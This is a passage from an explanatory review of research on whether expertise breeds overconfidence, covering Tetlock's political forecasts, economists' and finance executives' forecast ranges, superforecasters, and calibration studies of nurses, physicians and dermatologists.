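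Students choose their classes, so those who take finance might already differ from the others. In two other experiments that Atir summarizes, the researchers avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to basic training on GPS or on another topic. Those who learned about GPS claimed more knowledge of invented GPS terms. They were also more confident about real material that the training hadn't covered, and differences in test performance didn't explain this. Atir and Dunning think the training made people feel more expert and gave them a rough framework into which they could fit plausible but wrong meanings.

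Together, these studies suggest that overclaiming rises after a little study and falls after much more, much as people often expect confidence in general to do. But nobody has followed the same people from their first class to expertise, so the medical experts may always have been unusually careful about what they claimed to know, or the careless ones may have left the field.

### Explaining one's own field

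*Experts' and Novices' Perception of Ignorance and Knowledge in Different Research Disciplines* reports that experts in history, medicine, physics and psychology rated their knowledge of their field higher than novices rated theirs, whether the question was about what they knew or what they didn't. If the common saying that the more you know, the more you realize you don't know were right, the experts should have rated themselves as more ignorant. The experts presumably did know more, so their higher ratings don't make them overconfident, but the result does suggest that learning about a field need not make people feel humbler about it.

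In *The Curse of Expertise*, Fisher and Keil (2016) asked people to rate how well they could explain various topics and then had them write a full explanation. People with more expertise were more confident beforehand, but when they wrote the explanation, they were often surprised by how little they understood. A biology graduate, for example, may feel sure they can explain how nerves carry signals but get stuck after two sentences.

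People with more education accurately judged their understanding of topics that were merely familiar, but overrated their understanding of topics related to what they had studied at college. This suggests that the problem was not a general tendency of educated people to think highly of themselves.

A third experiment traced the illusion to people not realizing how much detail they had forgotten. They may remember having understood the subject, perhaps well enough to pass an exam, and take this as evidence that they still understand it.

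If forgetting is the cause, the "curse" should be worst for people who studied a subject for years and then stopped using it. It should affect a chemistry graduate who went into marketing more than a working chemist. Specialists who regularly teach or explain their work have frequent chances to discover gaps in their knowledge, as Fisher and Keil's participants did when they wrote their explanations. But many senior professionals stop doing the detailed work that earned them their reputations, and a hospital director who last operated ten years ago may be much like the chemistry graduate.

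A drop in someone's self-rating after a failed explanation is also different from a gap between confidence and accuracy, because people can explain something poorly and still make good judgments about it. An experienced mechanic may correctly diagnose an engine from its sound without being able to say what causes the sound.

### Feeling like an expert

Feeling like an expert might also make someone less willing to consider other views, which would make a one-sided search for reasons worse. In *When self-perceptions of expertise increase closed-minded cognition*, Ottati, Price and colleagues (2015) proposed that social norms cause this. We generally expect people to be open-minded, but we allow experts to be more dogmatic because we think they have earned it. People who come to see themselves as experts may then allow themselves to be more dogmatic too. Ottati and colleagues call this "earned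 dogmatism", and they reported that making people feel more expert made them more closed-minded.

Calin-Jageman published direct replications of the experiments in 2018 and found the effect with only some of the methods used to make people feel expert. If feeling expert were enough to close people's minds, any method that produced the feeling should have worked. The mixed results make it more likely that particular methods had effects besides making people feel expert, though some of the methods that failed may have been too weak to change how people saw themselves.

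The measure of closed-mindedness also has limits. Some of the researchers, answering questions on Reddit as OPEN-MINDED_EXPERTS in *Science AMA Series*, said they had chosen a measure that responds to small, short-term changes in a person's situation. They had not measured whether people would look for other information. A brief experiment of this kind also can't reproduce the effects of years of training, because it changes how expert people feel without changing what they know. The studies of overclaiming suggest that feeling expert and knowing more can have opposite effects. Earned dogmatism is therefore at most a possible reason why some experts stop listening.

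The Rutgers news release *Expertise as a Liability?* describes six studies that included finance chiefs' predictions of stock-market returns and baseball umpires' calls. After negative feedback, experts were more likely than novices to make overly precise predictions. Being wrong is a good reason to give a wider range next time, but experts may resist doing so because the mistake threatens their view of themselves as experts, which is less of a concern for beginners.

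If this is right, experts and novices who are equally overprecise on a quiz, as in the study by McKenzie and colleagues, could still come to differ at work, where people tell them when they are wrong. Feedback may also be less dependable as a way to correct experts over a career, because it might make them more stubborn, at least in the short term, even if it makes beginners more careful.

### Why reviews give different answers

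Sanchez and Dunning's review, *Are experts overconfident?*, brings together research from several disciplines and finds that some researchers call experts overconfident while others call them underconfident. Part of the disagreement disappears once the results are sorted by the type of overconfidence and the way researchers identified the experts:

| | Experts by experience | Experts by title or degree | Experts by knowledge test |
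|---|---|---|---|
| Overprecision | Overprecise | Overprecise | Overprecise |
| Overestimation | Usually overestimate | Usually overestimate | Mixed results |
| Overplacement | Little evidence | Little evidence | Tend to underplace themselves |

The hard–easy effect could explain the mixed results for people who did well on a knowledge test. Researchers who choose experts by title or years of service will include some who know little, and these people can overrate themselves by more.

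Underplacement among knowledgeable people is compatible with Moore and Healy's finding that people think they did better than others on easy tasks, because a quiz that is easy for an expert may be hard for everyone else. Suppose a specialist expects everyone to score five out of ten on a quiz, and then scores nine. Having no other information about the quiz, she concludes that it was fairly easy and guesses that other people averaged seven. If they actually averaged five, she thinks she beat the average by two points when she beat it by four.

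Economists sometimes also measure overconfidence by looking for unwise behaviour or inaccurate predictions. Sanchez and Dunning find that experts are overconfident on this measure too. But people can behave unwisely for other reasons. A chief executive who overpays for another company may have overrated her own judgment, or may have wanted to run a larger company whatever it cost the shareholders. An inaccurate forecast shows overconfidence only if the forecaster was sure of it.

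Overprecision is the only error that appears in experts however researchers define them. Sanchez and Dunning think this is probably because it is so common in everyone. So finding that surgeons or engineers give ranges that are too narrow shows very little about the effect of their training. Similarly, experienced people can usually overestimate themselves, but no more than they did as beginners.

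## Scored forecasts by experts in politics, economics and finance

Most of the tests described so far used questions with known answers. But political analysts, economists and finance executives are paid partly to predict what will happen. Researchers can score those predictions too, if the experts give each one a probability and someone keeps a record until the outcome is clear.

### Twenty years of political forecasts

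In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed how badly American political advisers had misjudged the Soviet Union and how easily they explained their mistakes away. He recalled in a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, that liberals had been sure Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives had been sure the Soviet Union was permanent. Tetlock decided to score forecasts. He collected them for almost 20 years and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005; new edition 2017).

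About 284 people took part, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. According to *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's detailed summary of the book, they typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three possible outcomes according to how likely they thought each was, such as an economy growing by less than 1.75%, by 1.75% to 3.25%, or by more. They made roughly 28,000 forecasts, giving 82,361 separate probabilities.

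In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Tetlock said that when the experts gave an event a 90% chance, it happened about 70% of the time. The invented forecaster in the first section had the same record. Random errors in how people report their confidence would produce some of this gap, as they do in quizzes, but 20 points is a lot to attribute to such errors.

The experts were only slightly more accurate than someone who gave each of the three outcomes an equal chance, a strategy that Tetlock compared to a chimpanzee throwing darts. They were slightly less accurate than a simple rule that predicted more of the same, and much less accurate than statistical models.

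Neither years of experience nor specializing in a topic predicted how accurate the experts' forecasts were. The experts answered questions both inside and outside their own fields, so Tetlock could compare, for example, a China specialist's forecasts about China with those of a specialist in Canadian politics who followed China in the newspapers. Both are highly educated and think about politics for a living, which removes many of the differences that usually complicate comparisons of experts with novices. Collins concludes that expertise in a subject added less to accuracy than to confidence.

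### Where extra knowledge stops helping

Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, call this pattern the "diminishing marginal predictive returns of knowledge". People's forecasts improve a lot with the first facts they learn about a country, such as who governs it, when the next election is due and how often governments there lose. Later facts help less, and eventually new ones hardly help at all. Gardner and Tetlock think an attentive reader of a good newspaper is already near that point in politics and economics, and that a doctorate, a professorship or a Nobel Prize adds almost nothing further to predictive accuracy.

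One reason is that the timing of political events often depends on accidents. Intelligence analysts had known about the discontent in Tunisia and Egypt for decades and had often reported it. But a protest by a Tunisian fruit seller set off the revolts of 2011, and what followed depended on what millions of people expected one another to do. An Egyptian who would have joined a crowd of a hundred thousand had good reason to stay at home if only a hundred people turned up.

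An invented example shows how a specialist can know more and still forecast worse. A fragile government has a 5% chance of falling in any given year. Someone who knows only how often such governments fall says "5%" every year and gets an average Brier score of 0.0475. A specialist who can list forty of the government's weaknesses says "30%" every year and scores 0.11, more than twice as bad. When the government falls, the specialist can give a much better explanation than the other person and will probably feel vindicated.

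Diminishing returns from study lead to overconfidence only if confidence keeps rising with knowledge after accuracy levels off, as happened with the horse-racing handicappers when they saw 40 facts instead of five. A specialist who realized that the last hundred reports had added nothing would not gain confidence from them.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Tetlock also found that some experts forecast much better than others, depending on how they thought. He called the two styles of thinking "fox" and "hedgehog", names he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who had taken them from a line of ancient Greek poetry: "The fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing." Hedgehogs applied one grand theory, such as Marxism or libertarianism, to almost everything. They often called events certain or impossible, and were more likely to say "moreover" than "however" when explaining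 a forecast. Foxes drew on many ideas, looked for information in many places and were less sure of themselves. Most people fall somewhere in between.

Foxes were better calibrated than hedgehogs and had better resolution. They beat random guessing and sometimes the more-of-the-same rule, though not by much. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Left-wing and right-wing experts did about equally well.

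Specialist knowledge seems to have made the hedgehogs' forecasts worse, whereas specialists on average gained little from theirs. The hedgehogs were especially poor on long-range questions, where Tetlock found that they did worse than people who merely followed the news, and they did worst on long-range questions about their own field. A hedgehog who knows a lot about a country can find evidence there for almost any conclusion their theory favours, much like the invented specialist who overlooked the five contrary facts.

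However, Tetlock couldn't assign people to be hedgehogs, so those who built a career on one theory may have differed from foxes in other ways, such as by being more committed to a cause. Long-range forecasts about one region are also closely linked, so a hedgehog who expected the Soviet Union to last would have got many of them wrong through one mistake. The result is the most direct evidence that deep knowledge can harm judgment, but it concerns one group of experts and one kind of question.

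Hedgehogs also learned less from their mistakes. Tetlock used the odds people had stated beforehand to calculate how much they should have changed their minds after a surprising result. Foxes changed their minds by about 59% of that amount and hedgehogs by 19%. If a result should have reduced someone's confidence in a theory from 80% to 50%, a typical fox would have dropped to 62% and a typical hedgehog to 74%. In some exercises, hedgehogs became more confident when they should have become less.

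Experts of both kinds excused their failed predictions by saying that the event had almost happened, that it would happen later, or that they had been right to err on the side of caution. Hardly anyone made the same excuses for a rival whose prediction had failed. Many also remembered giving higher probabilities to the actual outcomes than they really had. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and justified caution, the hedgehogs still scored worse. Excuses and faulty memory can stop political experts from learning that they were wrong, even after they find out what happened.

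Foxes, however, overestimated the probability of detailed scenarios more than hedgehogs did. Tetlock asked some experts how likely Canada was to break up, and later asked them about a long list of scenarios that combined election results, referendums and economic downturns. The probabilities of all the scenarios should have added up to 100%, but the average total was 158%. For foxes it was 209%, presumably because they found it easier to imagine each scenario coming true. Even after they had scaled their answers back to 100%, the exercise left their forecasts as inaccurate as the hedgehogs'. Open-minded experts can evidently also be misled by their knowledge if they use it to imagine events in too much detail.

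The average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of all the foxes' and beat 95% of individual hedgehogs. Individual hedgehogs made large errors, but in different directions because they believed in different theories. A client who can consult ten hedgehogs with opposing views might therefore do well by averaging their forecasts, even though each hedgehog alone would be a poor guide.

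The economist John Cochrane, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, defends hedgehogs on other grounds. He thinks economists should judge what a policy would do if a government adopted it, and that sticking to a few simple principles helps them do so. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 that continued inflation would not keep unemployment down. Gardner and Tetlock doubt that hedgehogs are better at such forecasts but admit that this is hard to test, because a forecaster can always say the government didn't adopt quite the right policy. One famous success doesn't show that hedgehogs are better, because they make so many bold predictions that some will be right about events nobody else expected. Tetlock credits them with foreseeing the civil war in Yugoslavia and the end of the dot-com boom, but they also predicted a global depression and a Dow Jones index of 36,000.

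### Were the questions too hard?

The economist Bryan Caplan admires Tetlock's work but objects to the choice of questions. In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), he points out that Tetlock avoided questions that experts would find too easy. In Caplan's view, the study shows that experts are overconfident about controversial matters but leaves open whether they are overconfident about matters on which their field agrees. In a later review, which he summarizes in Bet On It's *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert*, he adds that the questions were too easy for the chimpanzee, meaning a random guesser. Tetlock had divided the possible answers into sensible ranges, which kept a random guesser from making absurd predictions, such as an economy growing a millionfold.

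Caplan also complains that readers overlook how badly laypeople did. Berkeley psychology students who made forecasts for comparison were much less accurate than the experts, and less accurate than random guessing. Tetlock agrees that people have misused his results. In a later paper, he and his colleagues write that reviewers often exaggerated how poorly the experts did, and that the book never showed that experts were no better than chimpanzees.

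The best reply to Caplan is that the experts also lost to the more-of-the-same rule, which was tested on the same questions. Experts who found a question unanswerable could also have given each outcome a probability of one third instead of saying "90%". But the hard–easy effect means that the 20-point gap applies only to questions like Tetlock's. It would be wrong to subtract 20 points from a political scientist's confidence in every claim, including the claim that incumbents usually have an advantage in elections.

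In *Judging Judgment* (2010), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita makes a different criticism, that Tetlock chose experts more for how many facts they knew than for their command of theory and methods. He thinks nobody should have expected facts alone to produce good forecasts, and argues that mathematical models of how decision-makers bargain do much better. If he is right about how Tetlock chose experts, the study is a poor guide to how well specialists could forecast with better methods. It is still a good test of how years of learning facts about a country affect someone's judgment.

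### Nuclear weapons and national borders

As a sideline to the main project, Tetlock asked small groups in 1988 and 1997 for forecasts of up to 25 years. He and his colleagues scored them once the last outcomes were clear in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports how well specialists and other forecasters predicted which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and which national borders would change. Lower scores are better, except for resolution.

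| | Nuclear weapons: specialists | Nuclear weapons: others | Borders: specialists | Borders: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.097 | 0.092 |
| Calibration error | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Resolution | 0.046 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.038 |
| Wrong when they gave more than 50% | 23% | 45% | 24% | 27% |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were clearly better, mainly because they could tell the likely countries from the unlikely ones. They also overestimated the danger less than the others did. On borders, specialist knowledge made almost no difference. The specialists were no worse calibrated than the others in either field.

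Tetlock and colleagues warn against reading too much into this. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and people had about a minute for each country. Only four of the 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 of the 34 in 1997 counted as specialists in nuclear weapons. The good result also rests on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a few people who were right about them could account for most of it. And 65% of the probabilities were zero, mostly for events that never happened, which makes almost anyone's calibration look good. The researchers didn't measure which forecasters were foxes and which were hedgehogs, so the exercise can't confirm or refute the finding about hedgehogs in their own field. It does show that knowing a subject can improve even very long-range forecasts, at least where there are visible signs of a country's intentions for years, as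 there are with a weapons programme.

### Economists and finance executives

Economic forecasters get results sooner and more regularly than political ones, which should make it easier for them to learn how confident to be. The Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected American economists' forecasts of growth, inflation and other figures since 1968, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia now runs it every quarter. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore analysed 16,559 of these forecasts. *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (The Irish Times, 2024) reports that the economists were 53% confident on average but right only 23% of the time. When they were 100% confident, they were right about two-thirds of the time. A summary in Psychology & Psychiatry Journal adds that the forecasts showed little sign of systematic optimism about the economy.

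Many of the economists were forecasting the same quarters, so the 16,559 forecasts are much weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be. Still, they cover more than half a century of booms and recessions. Liberty Street Economics, the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that forecasters in the same survey state about the right amount of uncertainty when looking less than a year ahead, but that their stated uncertainty doesn't match the size of their errors in longer forecasts. An economist forecasting next quarter's inflation is therefore probably less overconfident than Campbell and Moore's average.

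Economists who study how these forecasters revise their predictions also suspect overconfidence. Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, find that professionals revise too much. For example, a forecaster who expects 2% growth might get information that justifies 2.3%, raise the forecast to 2.6%, and later have to lower it. Forecasters trying to stand out from their rivals might do the same, but these professionals overreact to some public news and underreact to other public news, which Broer and Kohlhas can explain if forecasters overrate their own information. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, reach a similar conclusion. Tetlock's hedgehogs seem to do the opposite by changing their minds too little, but both groups may be making the same mistake of giving too much weight to what they have worked out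 for themselves.

Finance executives do even worse when they forecast a range. *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), by Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey, covers ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs gave ranges for the stock market's return over the next year. The executives were supposed to be 80% sure of each range, but the actual return fell inside only 36% of the time. If returns follow a bell curve and the ranges were centred correctly, they needed to be almost three times as wide to reach 80%. Because all the executives were forecasting the same market, this result also rests on only about ten years of independent outcomes.

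In a follow-up, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020), the same three economists and two colleagues tracked individual executives who answered repeatedly. When the market's return fell outside an executive's range, the executive's next range was wider but still far too narrow. The paper describes these executives as learning sensibly from their mistakes, but starting out so confident that a few misses couldn't correct them.

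These executives may lack the relevant expertise, because running a company's finances is not the same as forecasting the stock market. That explanation doesn't apply to professional currency forecasters. In 2003, Dilek Önkal and colleagues compared them with amateurs and found that the professionals' ranges contained the actual exchange rate no more often than the amateurs' did.

More training can even go with worse forecasts. In 1991, Frank Yates and colleagues asked finance students for probability forecasts of share prices and company earnings, and the graduate students were less accurate than the undergraduates. The researchers called this one of the hazards of "nascent expertise". Perhaps the graduate students had learned to notice many more signals about a company but had not yet learned that most of them don't predict its share price. Share prices are an extreme case. If public information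 reliably showed that a share would rise tomorrow, investors would buy it today and the price would already have risen. Training can therefore teach students very little about predicting share prices, so almost any confidence it gives them will be too much.

### Domain experts and skilled generalists

Comparing specialists with people who are good at forecasting in general is another way to test how much specialist knowledge helps. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on artificial intelligence (AI), climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Others were "superforecasters", who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests but usually had no special knowledge of these subjects.

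By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. According to its *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, experts answering questions in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Well-educated members of the public did much worse, with a score that would have beaten only about 3% of the tournament's participants. But neither the experts nor the superforecasters beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Tetlock's political experts had also struggled to beat simple rules like these decades earlier.

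The similar overall scores conceal large differences between subjects. The researchers looked at what probability each group had given to the progress that AI actually made, and at the groups' median forecasts for two climate technologies:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results reached on three AI tests | 21% to 44% | 7% to 20% | AI reached them |
| AI gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | Achieved in July 2025 |
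| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $3.50 per kg | $4.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

In every row, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. People who devote their careers to a technology may tend to expect a lot from it, which helps their accuracy only if the technology does well. This explanation is tentative because there were so few questions and the AI questions all depended on the same surge of progress. The results do suggest that knowledge of a field and forecasting skill can be about equally useful, and that neither is much more useful than checking the current trend when the subject changes slowly.

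Studies of forecasts about social science disagree on whether knowing the field helps. *Forecasting Social Science* covers 53,298 predictions about the results of 100 research projects. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but experts in the relevant field were no more accurate than other academics. UCLA Anderson Review describes a different project, in which teams of researchers forecast social trends and those with at least one expert on the topic did better. Teams that had published more on the topic were more accurate, but their confidence in their expertise or in their forecast did not predict accuracy.

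### Which experts people hear

People who choose experts often favor confidence over good judgment. Tetlock gave Knowledge at Wharton the example of a television producer choosing a guest to talk about Saudi Arabia. One expert confidently predicts a fundamentalist coup, while another describes the forces on both sides and concludes that probably nothing much will change. Tetlock said the producer will pick the first. In *Expert Political Judgment*, he describes an inverse relationship between the marks of good judgment and the qualities that the media value in a pundit.

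This kind of selection can make a profession look more overconfident than it is. Suppose a field has 100 experts, each right 70% of the time. Eighty are 70% confident and perfectly calibrated, and the other 20 are 90% confident. The profession's average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 4 points. If producers invite each of the confident experts four times as often as each of the others, half of all appearances will feature an overconfident expert, and viewers will see an average gap of 10 points. Nobody in this example became more confident through long study. But experts who notice which colleagues get invited might learn to sound surer than they are, and some may eventually become as confident as they sound.

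Employers and clients may also have reasons to prefer confidence. The economist Robin Hanson, in another reply to Gardner and Tetlock, says that firms to which he tried to sell better forecasting methods usually accepted that the methods worked but didn't want them. He suggests that an overconfident manager who promises too much may push a team harder and get more done, and that an accurate forecast can frighten off a project's supporters. These are observations and guesses, but they would explain why so few organizations check their experts' forecasts. When Kenneth Arrow, who later won a Nobel Prize in economics, found during the Second World War that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless, he was told that the commanding general knew this but needed them for planning.

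Famous experts have little to gain from being scored. Gardner and Tetlock point out that a well-known columnist who joined a forecasting contest would probably do no better than attentive readers and slightly worse than a simple rule. Tetlock had to promise his own experts anonymity, so they had no audience to impress. Because they were still overconfident, the rewards of appearing on television can't fully explain experts' overconfidence.

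Pundits may soon find it harder to avoid being scored. *The Prediction Archive* (Tabarrok, 2026) describes a public database that uses AI to find and check tens of thousands of past predictions. To Tabarrok's surprise, it ranked him first among individuals. A person's rank depends on how many predictions they made as well as how often they were right, because a short run of successes could be luck. Under the usual version of the formula, someone who is right 80 times out of 100 outranks someone who is right nine times out of ten. Tabarrok warns that the AI sometimes counts remarks about current events as predictions. Because the formula treats every prediction as either right or wrong, a pundit can climb the ranking by predicting only safe things, and readers can't tell from it whether that pundit's "almost certain" means 95% or 70%.

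## Studies of doctors, nurses and psychologists

Doctors, nurses and psychologists judge many similar cases over a career. Researchers can give beginners and veterans the same cases and compare their judgments with a known answer. Mistaken confidence can do harm quickly, because a doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order the test that would correct it.

### Nurses judging patients at risk

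*The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* (Yang, Thompson and Bland, 2012) compared 63 nursing students with 34 experienced nurses, who had worked for 12 years on average. In a mock hospital room, a computerized mannequin and a monitor showed five signs, such as heart rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Each participant assessed 25 cases taken from hospital records, judged whether each patient was at risk of a critical event, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers knew from the records which patients had later died, needed resuscitation or gone into intensive care.

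| | Students | Experienced nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments | 73.7% | 73.5% |
| Average confidence | 72.7% | 80.1% |
| Confidence–accuracy gap | −1.1 points | 6.6 points |

Experience made no detectable difference to accuracy. Allowing for chance, the experienced nurses might be three or four points more accurate than the students, but probably not more. They were seven points more confident than the students, and therefore overconfident. The students were underconfident by one point, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

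The nurses' confidence rose with experience while their accuracy did not, but the task gave experience little chance to help. Hospitals combine these five signs into a standard warning score, and a beginner who simply followed that score would have been right in 17 of the 25 cases (68%). On a real ward, an experienced nurse could also use other signs, such as a patient's skin turning grey. The experienced nurses may have brought to the task a level of confidence that their accuracy on the ward would justify.

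Yang and colleagues also calculated each person's calibration error, and the typical error was the same in both groups. The groups could still differ in the gap between confidence and accuracy. Both gave ratings that were too extreme, and such errors can cancel out in the gap but not in the calibration error. However, 25 judgments are far too few to measure one person's calibration error reliably.

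About 7.5% of the confidence ratings were below 50. Such a rating makes no sense as a probability of being right on a yes-or-no question, because anyone who thinks an answer is probably wrong should give the other one. Some participants evidently used the scale differently. If students did so more often, they were surer of themselves than their average suggests.

### Students, residents and faculty

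Charles Friedman and colleagues (2005) tested people at three levels of seniority and found a less regular pattern. They gave long written summaries of difficult cases to senior medical students, to residents in their third year of specialist training, and to faculty physicians who had finished that training at least two years earlier. According to *You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005), the summaries often left out the biopsy or scan that would have settled the diagnosis. Participants listed possible diagnoses, and the researchers counted a list as correct if it included the true one.

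The faculty were correct in 50% of cases and the residents in 44%. The average for everyone was 40%, so the students must have done worse than that. Friedman and colleagues did not ask for a probability. They asked how likely people were to seek help with the case, and treated those who were unlikely to do so as confident. Then they counted how often confidence and correctness disagreed:

| | Students | Residents | Faculty |
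|---|---|---|---|
| Cases where confidence and correctness disagreed | 22% | 37% | 36% |
| Share of those cases that were overconfident | 25% | 41% | 36% |
| Overconfident cases, as a share of all cases | 5.5% | 15% | 13% |
| Underconfident cases, as a share of all cases | 16.5% | 22% | 23% |

Residents were overconfident more often than students and slightly more often than faculty, so overconfidence did not rise steadily with experience. In all three groups, people more often doubted a correct diagnosis than trusted a wrong one.

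Friedman attributes the students' low figure to their knowing that the cases were far too hard for them. Someone who expects to be wrong will rarely be overconfident. Students are also supposed to ask for help, so even a student who felt sure of a diagnosis might have said they would consult someone, which would make students look less confident than they were.

The same figures give a rough idea of how often people recognized their mistakes. Residents were confident in about 27% of their wrong diagnoses and faculty in about 26%, compared with less than 10% for students. Faculty made fewer mistakes than residents, but a colleague judging by their confidence would have been no more likely to suspect a given mistake.

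### Confidence on hard cases

In 2013, Ashley Meyer and colleagues reported how 118 American general internists diagnosed four written cases, two easier and two harder. The doctors received the information in stages, beginning with the patient's history, and after each stage they gave their diagnoses and said how confident they were.

| | Easier cases | Harder cases |
|---|---|---|
| Right diagnoses | 55.3% | 5.8% |
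| Average confidence (out of 10) | 7.2 | 6.4 |

If we read 7.2 out of 10 as 72%, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 17 points on the easier cases to 58 on the harder ones. But this is weak evidence of how overconfident doctors usually are, because there were only two harder cases and nearly everyone got them wrong. The result depends heavily on which patients the researchers chose, as it did with Oskamp's single life history. One of the harder cases was a 68-year-old man with a fever, tiredness and a painful shoulder, symptoms that fit many diseases.

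The small fall in confidence is more informative because it shows that these doctors hardly distinguished between cases they diagnosed correctly about half the time and cases they almost always got wrong. The more confident they were, the fewer extra tests they asked for. They asked for more reference material on the harder cases, but Meyer's co-author Hardeep Singh says in *Bold and Wrong*, a podcast from the malpractice insurer CRICO, that they mostly didn't seek help when they most needed it.

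CRICO also reports that the doctors' age was unrelated to their accuracy or their confidence. Age is only a rough guide to experience, but this finding doesn't support the idea that older doctors are more overconfident. Meyer points out that doctors often treat a difficult patient and never hear what happened next. An unnoticed mistake can then look like a success. The selector in the earlier example similarly never learned about the rejected applicants.

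In a French study, *Physicians' metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) asked 52 physicians to read descriptions of 60 patients with acute headaches and decide which ones needed urgent investigation. Half of the descriptions contained at least one warning sign, such as a fever or a stiff neck. The physicians were right 78.6% of the time but 87.5% confident. In a typical case with two or more warning signs, 88% of them made the correct judgment, compared with 58% in a typical case with only one, but their confidence was about the same for both.

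Their resolution was also low, with the typical physician only four points more confident when right than when wrong. This may be partly because people who average nearly 90% confidence have little room to go higher. Even so, a colleague could easily miss the difference between a doctor who is 84% sure and one who is 88% sure. The physicians were also slightly more confident when they wrongly dismissed an urgent case than when they raised a false alarm, although the first mistake is usually more dangerous.

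Seniority made no detectable difference to confidence or resolution, but only 11 of the 52 physicians had more than 15 years of experience, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Lakhlifi and colleagues also report that when the physicians estimated their total score at the end, they underestimated it by about ten points. An underestimate would fit the distinction between overestimation and overprecision, but the published figures conflict, because the median estimate of 83% is higher than the median score of 78%.

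### How much experience and confidence tell us

Most studies of clinicians are small, so researchers have combined them in meta-analyses, which average results across many studies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians who made judgments about mental health or psychological questions, such as diagnosing a disorder or predicting how a patient would fare. Clinicians with more education or experience were more accurate on average, by 0.12 standard deviations.

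That is a very small difference. If we picked one more experienced and one less experienced clinician at random, the more experienced one would be more accurate about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance, assuming that accuracy follows a bell curve. Spengler and colleagues describe the effect as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%, which sounds larger. A common conversion turns this effect size into success rates of 47% and 53%, and the difference of six percentage points is almost 13% of 47.

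In *A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making*, Miller, Spengler and Spengler (2015) combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians. They found a correlation of 0.15 between confidence and accuracy, so confidence accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. Of two judgments, the more confident one would be the more accurate about 55 times in 100, with a margin of error from about 52 to 58.

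Miller and colleagues conclude that confidence matches accuracy better than people had assumed. They also found signs that journals had favoured small studies with weak or negative results, so the true correlation may be somewhat higher. But a correlation can't show whether clinicians are overconfident. Suppose three psychologists are right 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, and are 80%, 90% and 100% confident. Their confidence correlates perfectly with their accuracy, but all three are overconfident by 30 percentage points.

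The correlation also varied a good deal between studies. It was weakest when clinicians made repeated judgments and stronger when they worked from written materials or judged more common problems. A therapist's confidence about a rare outcome, such as violence, may therefore be an even weaker guide to accuracy than the average suggests.

Because experience improves accuracy so little, even a modest rise in confidence would make experienced clinicians more overconfident. Neither meta-analysis measured whether confidence rises with experience, but some newer studies have.

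### Skin lesions and years of practice

Dermatologists often have to decide whether a dark patch on someone's face is an early melanoma or something harmless. Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience*, had 157 dermatologists and residents examine magnified images of such patches online. They chose among six diagnoses and rated their confidence in words. Biopsies had already established the right answers. The results for 2,445 assessments, grouped by how long people had used a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin), were:

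| Years of use | Rated "confident" | Right overall | Right when confident | Right when not confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 28% | 48% | 47% | 44% |
| 1–4 | 55% | 50% | 56% | 33% |
| 5–8 | 60% | 48% | 49% | 46% |
| Over 8 | 65% | 49% | 55% | 37% |

The last two columns leave out assessments that people rated "uncertain". The most experienced group was confident more than twice as often as the beginners but only about one point more accurate. When two groups are equally accurate and one is much more confident, they can't both be well calibrated. But people gave their ratings in words, so we can't tell which group was miscalibrated. The beginners may have been underconfident and the veterans about right.

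Experience may have improved resolution. Among people with more than eight years of practice, confident diagnoses were right 19 percentage points more often than unconfident ones, compared with three points among beginners. But the group with five to eight years did no better than the beginners. The most experienced group also made safer decisions in one respect, choosing to watch and wait for 20% of the melanomas, compared with 23% for the beginners and 32% for those with five to eight years.

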